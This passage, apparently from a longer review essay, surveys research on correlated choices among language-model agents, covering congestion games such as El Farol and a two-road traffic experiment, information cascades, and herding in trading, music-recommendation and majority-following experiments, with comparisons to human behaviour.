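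Other evidence suggests that difficulty does not explain all of the agreement between models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other models' choices to correct for how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the two models' writing was. This is much lower than the raw figures but still above chance, and the correction probably removes some real similarity between models along with the effect of difficulty.

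The Fermi problems are also useful because they show the direction of the models' errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models tended to miss on the same side of the truth, whereas difficulty alone should scatter guesses on both sides. All the models pulled their estimates towards about a million, but even after the researchers removed that common tendency, the models' average errors per question correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. Misleading questions could still push the models towards the same errors, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

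If every copy misjudges the same news, the bank runs out of cash whether the news was hard to interpret or the model has an odd habit. The objection still matters for choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with another is useless if they all get the question wrong. It also matters for judging whether people would have done any better, which leaderboards of models can't show.

### Measured against people

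Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play a game that people had already played. Two companies race to develop a technology, and in each round a company chooses either a slow, safe step or a faster one that risks losing everything at the end. An algorithm sorted the first five rounds of 340 records of human play and 420 records of play by seven models into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, but every game by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two of them.

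A model could match the human average closely without varying in the way people did. GPT-5.4-nano took the unsafe step 54% of the time, almost the same as the human 56%. It was also the most varied of the models, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns. Pham and colleagues present these results as exploratory, and they also found that rewording the game could change how a model played it.

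Other comparisons also suggest that models' answers vary less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a number-guessing game in which a model favoured the same popular guesses as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked the numbers in between much less often. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that, in a survey of feelings across cultures, different models' answers correlated at 0.72 with one another and at 0.47 with people's. Human answers were generally more spread out, with some exceptions for Latin American respondents.

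These tests give every copy the same prompt, whereas real households differ in their savings, their debts and what they tell their assistants. Different inputs should produce different actions, so the laboratory figures may well overstate how alike deployed copies would be. How much variety the inputs restore is uncertain. *The Chameleon's Limit* found that models remained too uniform when they played many different characters, even after further training aimed at portraying the characters. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) changed the wording of the task and added examples of human decisions. Both changes moved the models closer to human behaviour, but neither reproduced the full range of choices that people make.

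## Congestion when everyone makes the same choice

Drivers who all head for the same bridge at 7:40 slow one another down, and some would arrive sooner if they waited until eight. Their choices are strategic substitutes, so a driver who expects a crowd has good reason to go elsewhere. Congestion becomes serious when everyone expects the crowd in the same place and switches to the same alternative.

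### A forecast that defeats itself

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. In Arthur's version, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 people and otherwise stays home.

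Suppose the local paper printed an attendance forecast and everybody believed it. If the forecast was 30, all 100 people would go, and if it was 80, nobody would. Any forecast would be wrong. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later account, Arthur likened this to the Liar's Paradox and concluded that people's expectations would be forced to differ.

Arthur then simulated the bar. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each of the 100 simulated people a random handful. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. Individuals kept changing rules, but at any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer. This split corrected itself because if 70% of the rules predicted more than 60 for a while, only about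 30 people would come, which would improve the record of the rules that predicted about 30.

This correction depends on people using different rules. Arthur noted that if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. He left open what would happen if everyone held the same set of rules, but the answer follows from his set-up. Everyone has seen the same attendance figures, so they would all rank the rules the same way and follow the same one. Attendance would then be either 0 or 100 each week.

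Random choice can partly replace variety in strategy. If each of the 100 people independently went with probability 0.6, attendance would fall between 50 and 70 in about 19 weeks out of 20, even though they all followed the same policy. Congestion depends on whether their actual choices coincide. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that a correlation of ρ between the choices of N agents multiplies the variance of attendance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With 100 people, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance 10.9 times as large and widens the range from 50 to 70 to roughly 28 to 92.

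In 1997, Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* turned the problem into what became known as the minority game. Each player independently picks one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win, and nobody wins if they all pick the same side. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* notes that when the numbers on each side fluctuate less, the typical minority is larger and the players earn more points in total.

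### Two roads and one added sentence

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested language-model agents on a road version of the problem. Two identical roads connect a suburb to a business district. A road that carries n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so both roads take 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. If a share p of the drivers uses one road, the mean travel time across all drivers is

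p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The time lost therefore grows with the square of the distance from an even split. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes to the average driver's trip, and a 90:10 split adds 25.6 minutes.

The even split is also a Nash equilibrium. With 25 drivers on each road, a driver who switched would be one of 26 on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60. A 47:3 split is far from equilibrium. A driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but if she alone switched, she would be one of four on the other road and take 26.4 minutes. Selfish drivers who could predict one another would move towards the even split, which is best for everybody.

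The main experiment used 50 agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. Every morning, each agent received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the past five days, and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers compared four broadcasts, running each one ten times for 60 days. The last broadcast included a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested.

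| Broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| Tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| Tip plus warning | 4% | 7% | 95 |

Without a broadcast, the crowd swung back and forth between the roads. One morning in one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. The agents had no message in common and could not see one another, but the congestion they shared pushed them the same way.

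With the tip, travel times came close to the 60.8 minutes that 50 drivers would average if each chose a road by coin flip. The warning then increased travel times by 30 minutes. About 48 of the 50 agents drove on the crowded road every day, apparently because each expected the others to follow the tip. In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of their stated reasons, though a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer.

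The agents' shared forecast failed in the same way as Arthur's newspaper forecast. They all expected many drivers to switch roads, so hardly any did, and the forecast was wrong day after day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, but experience did not correct the forecast, and none of the runs escaped the congestion. In smaller groups of 20, agents switched roads after only 3% of their slow days, and the few that reached the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

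The agents responded at once when the broadcast changed, so habit alone does not explain their choices. On day 31, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times, and at least 96% of the agents chose the emptier road that morning. The traffic jam moved to that road for a day, and then travel times fell to around 70 minutes. When the researchers made the opposite change, no agents took the emptier road on the first day.

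More information did not reliably help. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the mean travel time from 95 to 86 minutes, but only 13% of the agents took the road with the shorter time. Adding the same figures to the plain tip raised the mean from 64 to 80 minutes, because 82% of the agents then took the recommended road. The problem can also occur without a language model. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who followed a simple learning rule, with a random element in each choice. These drivers averaged 61 minutes when they learned only from their own trips, and 91 when they all received the travel times for both roads.

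Warning only some of the agents shortened travel times. About 70% of agents who received the travel times took the emptier road, which is too many, and only about 4% of those who received the warning did, which is far too few. If 30% of the agents get the warning and the rest get the travel times, almost exactly half of all agents should take the emptier road. In groups of 50, the lowest travel time was 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents received the warning, compared with 71 when none did and 95 when all did. This simple average predicts about 60 minutes for 12 warned agents, so it misses some of the daily swings, but it explains why a message that lengthens travel times when everyone receives it can shorten them when a minority does.

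### Other models, and more reasoning

The mean travel time depends on two things: how far the average share of agents on the previously emptier road is from one half, and how much that share varies from day to day. Ezaki and colleagues write this as

mean time = 60 + 160 × [(average share − ½)² + variance of the share]

The formula helps explain why the warning did less damage with two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of their agents already avoided the recommended road when they received the tip alone. Only about a quarter took it, and trips took about 86 minutes with Claude and 79 with Gemini. The warning cut that share to 13% for both models, which raised the formula's first term by 11 to 13 minutes. But the daily swings also shrank, so the net increase in trip time was only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

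The researchers called a run "frozen" if one road had a large and lasting majority and at most a fifth of the agents changed roads each day. None of the Claude or Gemini runs met this definition, although in three of the five Claude runs with the warning, the share of agents changing roads was less than one percentage point above the limit. Claude and Gemini were less extreme than GPT-5.4 mini under the warning, but they still did not share the roads well.

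GPT-5.4 mini did considerably better when it could reason before answering. With the warning, it averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, with no frozen runs, compared with 92 minutes without reasoning. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. Without reasoning, Luna averaged 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. At its default reasoning setting, it froze in all ten runs and averaged about 90 minutes, with or without the warning.

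Luna may have supplied its own warning. In one run with the plain tip, 88% of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. An agent that thinks one step ahead expects the others to follow the tip, but it chooses badly if it overlooks that they are thinking one step ahead too.

The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-5.4 mini, one paraphrase of the warning gave the same 95 minutes, but another gave 83. Every prompt also included an instruction to think about other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing.

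### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play the game for 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. The shorter a person's own trips were, the larger their bonus. The six groups that received the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Twenty people choosing by coin flip would average 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

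Of the 119 participants who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 96 said it had influenced them moderately or strongly. But it influenced them in opposite directions, with 38 saying they usually took the road that looked faster and 47 saying they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch.

Ezaki and colleagues measured this variety by calculating how often each participant took the previously emptier road. If all the participants were flipping the same fair coin, their rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.09 by chance. The actual standard deviation was 0.25 with the travel times and 0.27 with the warning. The differences were also stable. Participants' rates in the first and second halves of the session had correlations of 0.73 and 0.81 in the two conditions. Some people consistently followed the broadcast and others consistently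 went against it, and the average rate was 51%.

The agents' rates had standard deviations of 0.09 with the travel times and 0.03 with the warning, about what chance would produce if the agents were identical. Their first-half and second-half rates correlated at only 0.14 and 0.23, respectively. In effect, every agent chose between the roads with the same probabilities. With the warning, the agents nearly always chose the crowded road. Of the 100 agents, 98 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

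When all agents choose a road with the same odds, little harm results as long as those odds are roughly even, as they were with the plain tip. But one sentence can change the odds for the whole population at once. The agents' choices were also not fully independent. With the plain tip, the share of the 50 agents on the recommended road had about five times the variance that independent choices would give. By Mori and Johnson's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two agents' choices.

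It is less certain whether variety kept the human groups balanced, because the experiment did not manipulate variety. The comparison with the agents is also imperfect because people were playing for money and their instructions did not ask them to anticipate how others would react.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents in 24 groups of 20, all of which received the tip and the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI systems, but not how many. The table gives mean travel times in minutes, with the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

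| Agents among the 20 drivers | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

People learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of the people took it in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. If all 15 agents drive on one road, the five people help the group most by taking the other. The trip then takes 80 minutes on the agents' road and 40 on the other, for a mean of 70, and the actual mean was 71. The participants did this without knowing much about the makeup of their group. Their average guess at the proportion of AI players was 63% when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

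A city that tested such an assistant on a quarter or even half of its drivers would have seen no increase in average travel times, because the other drivers would have compensated for the assistants' uniformity. They can do this fully only while agents make up at most half of the traffic. Beyond that, too few people are left to fill the other road. The harm is therefore superadditive, and a small trial would be misleading. The city might get an earlier warning by comparing people's arrival times with the agents', since with ten agents the people were already arriving nine minutes sooner.

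The evidence on group composition is weakened because the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first, which partly tied composition to when participants arrived. In all eight sets of groups, the split was more uneven when the share of agents was larger, which is significant (p = 0.004) if the sets are independent. If sets recruited together count as one, there are too few for any result to be significant. Chance is still a poor explanation for the steep rise between 10 and 20 agents, because the rise is large and close to what the arithmetic of the roads requires.

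### Why a cost would not have helped

Economists usually treat congestion as an externality and propose a toll to correct it, but drivers in the frozen populations failed to switch roads even though switching would have helped both themselves and the other drivers overall. At a 47:3 split, a driver who moves to the emptier road saves 68.8 minutes. Her move also saves 1.6 minutes for each of the 46 drivers still on the crowded road and adds 1.6 minutes for each of the three already on the other road, a net saving of another 68.8 minutes.

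Even an accurate toll might fail here. Suppose the city charged more on whichever road was busier. An agent that expects the others to rush to the recommended road would also expect a higher toll there, giving it one more reason to stay on its current road. The agents did not correctly predict what the others would do, and they would need to do so to anticipate the toll correctly.

A per-action cost function is no better. The roads are identical, and agents got stuck on different roads in different runs, so no fixed penalty for taking Route A could be right. The harmful action was taking the road that nearly everyone else was taking, and you can't identify that road from one agent's choice alone.

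Quantilizers could make the same mistake. Suppose the base distribution is how people drove under the warning, with 51% taking the recommended road and 49% the other one. If every quantilizer expects a rush to the recommended road, it will rank the other one higher. With q = 0.5, each would take the other road with probability 98%, only twice as often as a person does, and fifty of them would average about 97 minutes. With q = 0.9, the probability would be 54% and the average about 61 minutes. These figures are extrapolated from the experiment, but they show that a little optimization can cause congestion when every agent favors the same road. This danger isn't visible in the human data, because people take each road about half the time and rarely all choose the same one at once.

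### Copies that need to choose differently

An agent that knew the others were copies of it could in principle predict them well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling thirteen language models that the other players were running the same model. The copies played single rounds without communicating. The researchers scored each game so that 0 was the Nash equilibrium payoff, 1 was the best joint result and −1 the worst.

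Copies of a model generally did well in games that reward matching, because two copies that reason the same way tend to choose the same option. In the game that rewards choosing differently, several of the eleven open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The two hosted frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly all the two-player games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewards choosing differently, so copies of a capable model can avoid making the same choice. With two options, copies that choose independently at random with the same probabilities will differ at most half the time, so a score near 1 means that the copies found some difference between their positions. That difference may have been that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

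It is unclear how far this ability extends beyond pairs. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with four to six agents in two teams, but left out the hosted models because of the cost. In the congestion game with two options, eight of the eleven open models scored below 0, while the best two scored about 0.5. With a third option, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every team game. In the two-road experiment, every agent's prompt included its number, so odd-numbered drivers could have taken one road and even-numbered drivers the other, but no population settled into this pattern.

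### How much capacity there is

Mori and Johnson studied a version of Arthur's bar problem with very small groups. In their main comparison, four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only two of them. If each agent tossed a fair coin, they would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

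Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find the same patterns in the recent past and so act together, but their data does not establish this. They acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned and how the researchers added randomness. They also report no margins of error for the two percentages.

Some of the overload may also have occurred simply because agents requested the resource too often. In a separate test with three agents and room for one, agents with an optimistic personality overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, and cautious ones did so in 25%. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and three agents that independently made a request 80% of the time would produce about the same amount of overload. In the two-road formula, this corresponds to a wrong average share, which can cause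 overload even when agents don't act together. Making such agents more independent of one another would therefore hardly help.

A companion study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), examined when more sophisticated agents are an advantage. Seven small, old language models predicted how many agents would request a resource next, and an outside program turned each prediction into a probability of making a request. The more sophisticated populations mixed different models and learned from their results. They overloaded the resource more often than agents that simply tossed coins when it could serve less than about half of the population, but they almost never overloaded it when it could serve clearly more than half. The crossover stayed near one half in groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents.

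Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the blocs that form. In the most elaborate version, where agents could also sense and join groups, the seven agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, plus one loner. Three cars that always choose alike overload two chargers but fit within a capacity of four. Diversity therefore helps only if it splits the population into blocs small enough to fit the capacity.

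Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. However, in the simplest population, each agent made its own random choice at a rate already set to match the capacity. The learning agents were at a disadvantage partly because they were not given the capacity. Identical software without that preset rate, or without independent randomness, could do much worse. In the same study, a population of identical models that learned from results had the most overload when capacity was scarce.

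In all these experiments, agents make one choice per round and cannot change it once they see the crowd. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, let agents come and go as conditions changed. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The agents all acted at the same moment, but each could move only one square per step. Each kept its own memory and could talk to its neighbours. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12 instead of swinging between an empty bar and a packed one. Agents inside were told when the bar was crowded and could leave. They stayed 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was not. Talking also had an effect. The agents consistently gathered into groups before the bar filled up, and some of their messages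 invited others to come along.

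## Herding on the choices of others

People who know little about their options may reasonably treat a crowd as evidence that an option is good, whereas on a congested road a crowd is a reason to go elsewhere. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that people who reason this way can all make the same mistake, even though each is sensible and nobody gains anything from conforming.

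### How a cascade starts

Suppose 1,000 farmers choose one after another between two new varieties of wheat, A and B. Only one variety will survive a coming blight, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the survivor. Every farmer has run a small private trial, which points to the right variety two times in three. Farmers can see what their predecessors planted but not their trial results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own trial.

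The first farmer has only her own trial to go on, so her choice reveals its result. The second farmer compares that result with his own. If the two agree, he plants the same variety, and if they conflict, the evidence is balanced and he goes by his own trial. His choice therefore reveals his result too.

If the first two farmers have both planted A, the third knows of two trials that favoured A, and her own can add at most one in favour of B. She therefore plants A whatever her trial found. The fourth farmer learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position and also plants A, as does everyone after him. This pattern is called an information cascade. If the first two farmers had planted different varieties, their results would have cancelled out and the third would have relied on her own trial.

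The first two farmers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair faces the same odds. A cascade is therefore wrong one time in five. The chance that one has begun by the tenth farmer is more than 98%, so the results of some 990 trials usually go unused.

The rule for ties affects these numbers. Banerjee likewise assumes that indifferent people follow their own signal, and chose this rule because it minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin instead. The second farmer's choice then reveals less about that farmer's signal, and by their formula a cascade among these farmers would be wrong two times in seven.

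In Banerjee's more extreme example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a tip, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then get private tips that favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels the first, so she goes by A's slight initial advantage, and all 100 people end up at A. If she had followed her own tip, everyone after her would have gone to B.

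Her choice was reasonable for her, but it kept the 98 people behind her from learning what she knew. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, and shows that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing what anyone else chose. For instance, if the first 101 farmers planted without looking at one another's fields, the chance that most of them would be wrong would be below one in 3,000.

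Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on. Suppose someone publishes one more trial that favours B and is no more reliable than a farmer's own. A farmer whose own trial also favours B now has two results on each side, so she goes by her own and plants B, even if 900 farmers before her planted A. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and other mass behaviour can reverse suddenly.

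### Fewer mistakes, but all at once

A farmer who relies only on her own trial plants the wrong variety one time in three. When farmers choose in sequence and watch their neighbours, the fifth and sixth are wrong about 23% of the time, and the rate for later farmers approaches 20%. Anyone who reviewed the choices one at a time would correctly conclude that watching the neighbours helps each individual farmer.

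If all 1,000 farmers decided independently, an average of about 333 would plant the wrong variety, and the chance that more than half would do so is less than one in a trillion trillion. If they watch one another, the average falls to about 200, but almost all of that average comes from a one-in-five chance that nearly everyone plants the wrong variety. If the region can feed itself as long as half its fields survive, copying raises the chance of famine from practically zero to about one in five.

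If each wrong choice adds a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm falls by 40%, because the expected number of wrong choices has fallen by that much. If n failed fields instead cause n²/100 units of harm, the formula used for the savings assistants, the expected total harm rises from about 1,100 units to about 2,000.

The harm depends partly on why a farmer plants A. Her choice gives her neighbours evidence if she based it on her own trial, but not if she copied them. A per-action cost function assigns the same number in both cases, so raising that number wouldn't help.

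### People in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory on students in 1997. Each student privately drew a ball that indicated the right urn two times in three. The students then took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Cascades formed often, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Even so, people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which reports an experiment, cites a 2010 meta-study in which Weizsäcker found that participants followed their own information more often than was good for them. According to later work, they overweight it only when it conflicts with what others have chosen. This tendency hurts the individual but helps everyone who chooses later, because the individual's choice still carries information. Watching others can also be harmful. In one recent game, participants moved four at a time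 and misread their predecessors so badly that they would have done better to ignore them.

Markets add a price, which can remove the reason to herd. Cipriani and Guarino studied this in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London, who traded in groups of eight. A share was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Each trader could receive a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In every round, the traders stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picked one of them to trade, and the price adjusted.

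In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflected the information in each trade. After one purchase, it rose to 70. A trader with a bad signal would then value the share at 50 and should sell, while one with a good signal would value it at about 84 and should buy. The best policy was always to follow one's own signal. In the other version, the price moved as if most trades were random noise, so it didn't fully reflect the information in them. After a run of purchases, the share could be underpriced even in the estimate of a trader with a bad signal, who could then profit by following the crowd.

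### Language models in the same market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table compares the models' average with the professionals' results, as shares of all decisions. The breakdown of the professionals' cascade trades comes from Hansen and Lee (2026), an updated presentation of the same work.

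| Decision | People, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | People, lagging price | Models, lagging price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9.4% | 12% | 0% |
| of which with the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| of which against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| of which with no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

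(In most of the remaining decisions, traders followed one signal and sat out on the other, or did not trade at all.)

Hansen and Lee overstate the difference in herding when they summarize these results as cascades in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with around 20% for people. The human figure is 19% in one version and 12% in the other, and most of those trades did not follow the crowd. Professionals herded in about one decision in twenty and the models never did, which is a much smaller difference.

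The models mostly avoided herding by overlooking what the other traders had done. They valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, whatever the trading history. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52, although the sales were strong evidence that the share was worthless. Llama 3's stated reasons mentioned past trades much more often than the other models' did, but it too followed its own signal about 98% of the time or more.

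With the lagging price, this habit cost the models money. In one case the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 would have sold on a bad signal because it valued the share at 30, although the trading history made it worth 83. Herding would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it in those cases. In a third version, where the price never moved and the situation was close to that of the farmers, the models again followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been profitable in 38% of decisions.

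Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the agents whenever following the herd was optimal. With the lagging price, the agents now herded in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% in which herding would have been profitable, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 took most of the opportunities to herd, and Nova Pro took none. Without this information, agents instructed to act as a profit-maximizing professional or a robo-advisor behaved much like the original ones. A firm that trained its trading agents on results might still teach them to herd when it is optimal, since doing so raised profits.

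The experiment also gave every trader a private signal, which real AI traders may not have. Liu points out in *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the study, that almost all the information available to an AI system is public. Copies that each trust their own reading of the same news report will act alike without herding. Hansen and Lee saw a similar effect when they used red for the good signal and green for the bad one. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, so all its copies made the same error whatever the others did, but Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

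### Would a more human-like agent herd more?

In this market, the professionals herded in 5–6% of their decisions and the models did not, so a model that imitated the professionals more faithfully would herd more. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act like a typical human being, driven partly by greed and fear, but this did not make them follow the crowd. Training on records of human trades might well make them herd.

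A quantilizer could herd far more than the people it was based on. With the lagging price, herding would have been profitable in 39.5% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded profitably in only 4.1%, about one opportunity in ten. At each such opportunity, trading with the crowd regardless of one's signal maximizes expected utility. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of human choices, which would consist entirely of herding, so it would herd every time. This extrapolation assumes that the agent ranks the plans correctly and that the professionals were equally willing to herd at every opportunity. Under these assumptions, optimization would remove people's reluctance to herd, which lowers their earnings but limits cascades.

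Much larger experiments provide evidence against the view that models herd less than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a well-known study of music downloads, for 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, the researchers ran one population in which agents could not see one another's choices and 16 in which they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of those 16, agents also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

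The running counts shifted recommendations away from what the same model chose independently. By a standard measure of divergence, the average shift was about nine times the human shift when songs were listed in random order and four times when they were listed by popularity. In the popularity-ordered lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. For all 13 models, when songs were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

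Human crowds also recovered better. In 15 of 16 human groups, popularity matched the songs' underlying appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero when the lists were ordered by popularity. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the human and model experiments were not matched, because people listened to and downloaded music, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations.

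The two results are compatible if herding depends on how clear an agent's own evidence is. The trading agents had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, so they could calculate a price without considering anyone else. An agent that must choose four songs from a list of titles has little evidence except the counts. Imitating people more faithfully would therefore increase herding in the trading experiment and probably reduce it in the music one. Past human behavior does not reliably indicate which experiment a new task will resemble.

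More capable models herded less in the music experiment, but this may not hold everywhere. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that small models assessing applications in turn agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to later agents adopting the first one's decision. Large models could also agree this often because they read the same application in the same way, so these rates alone do not prove copying.

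### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents can also converge when they have nothing to learn from one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. Neither option was better, and the prompt did not ask for agreement. Öz (2026), reporting on the study's August 2026 publication in *Science Advances* in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, noted that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no reward.

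For nine of the ten models, one formula described the choices well. If m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

De Marzo and colleagues use β, which they call the majority force, to measure how strongly the majority attracts an agent. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first option. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the split stays the same. With β = 3.75, the probability is 82%, so the majority grows with each round of choices. The group never settles if β is below 1. It reaches complete agreement within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

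In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in none. For most models, the majority force (the tendency of agents to follow the majority) weakened as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo reached agreement at 1,000 agents in only one run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers measured a majority force well above the threshold for agreement at that size, but did not run a group to full agreement.

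Large crowds of agents may not always break up in this way, because the limit seems to depend on how well a model can read a long list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements with six models and found that they followed a 75:25 majority perfectly at every group size. Only slight majorities became harder to detect in larger groups. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a later study by De Marzo and others, the majority force of three newer models stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

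This may also explain why more capable models conformed more here and less in the music experiment. The options here were equivalent, so following the majority had no downside, and spotting a slight majority in a long list takes some skill. In the music experiment, the agents had lyrics to judge, and a better reader has more reason to rely on its own judgment. Agreement on a meaningless option is harmless in itself, but if the options were two equally good suppliers of a scarce medicine, the same tendency would leave every hospital dependent on one of them, and no single purchase would reveal why.

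### Herding under stress

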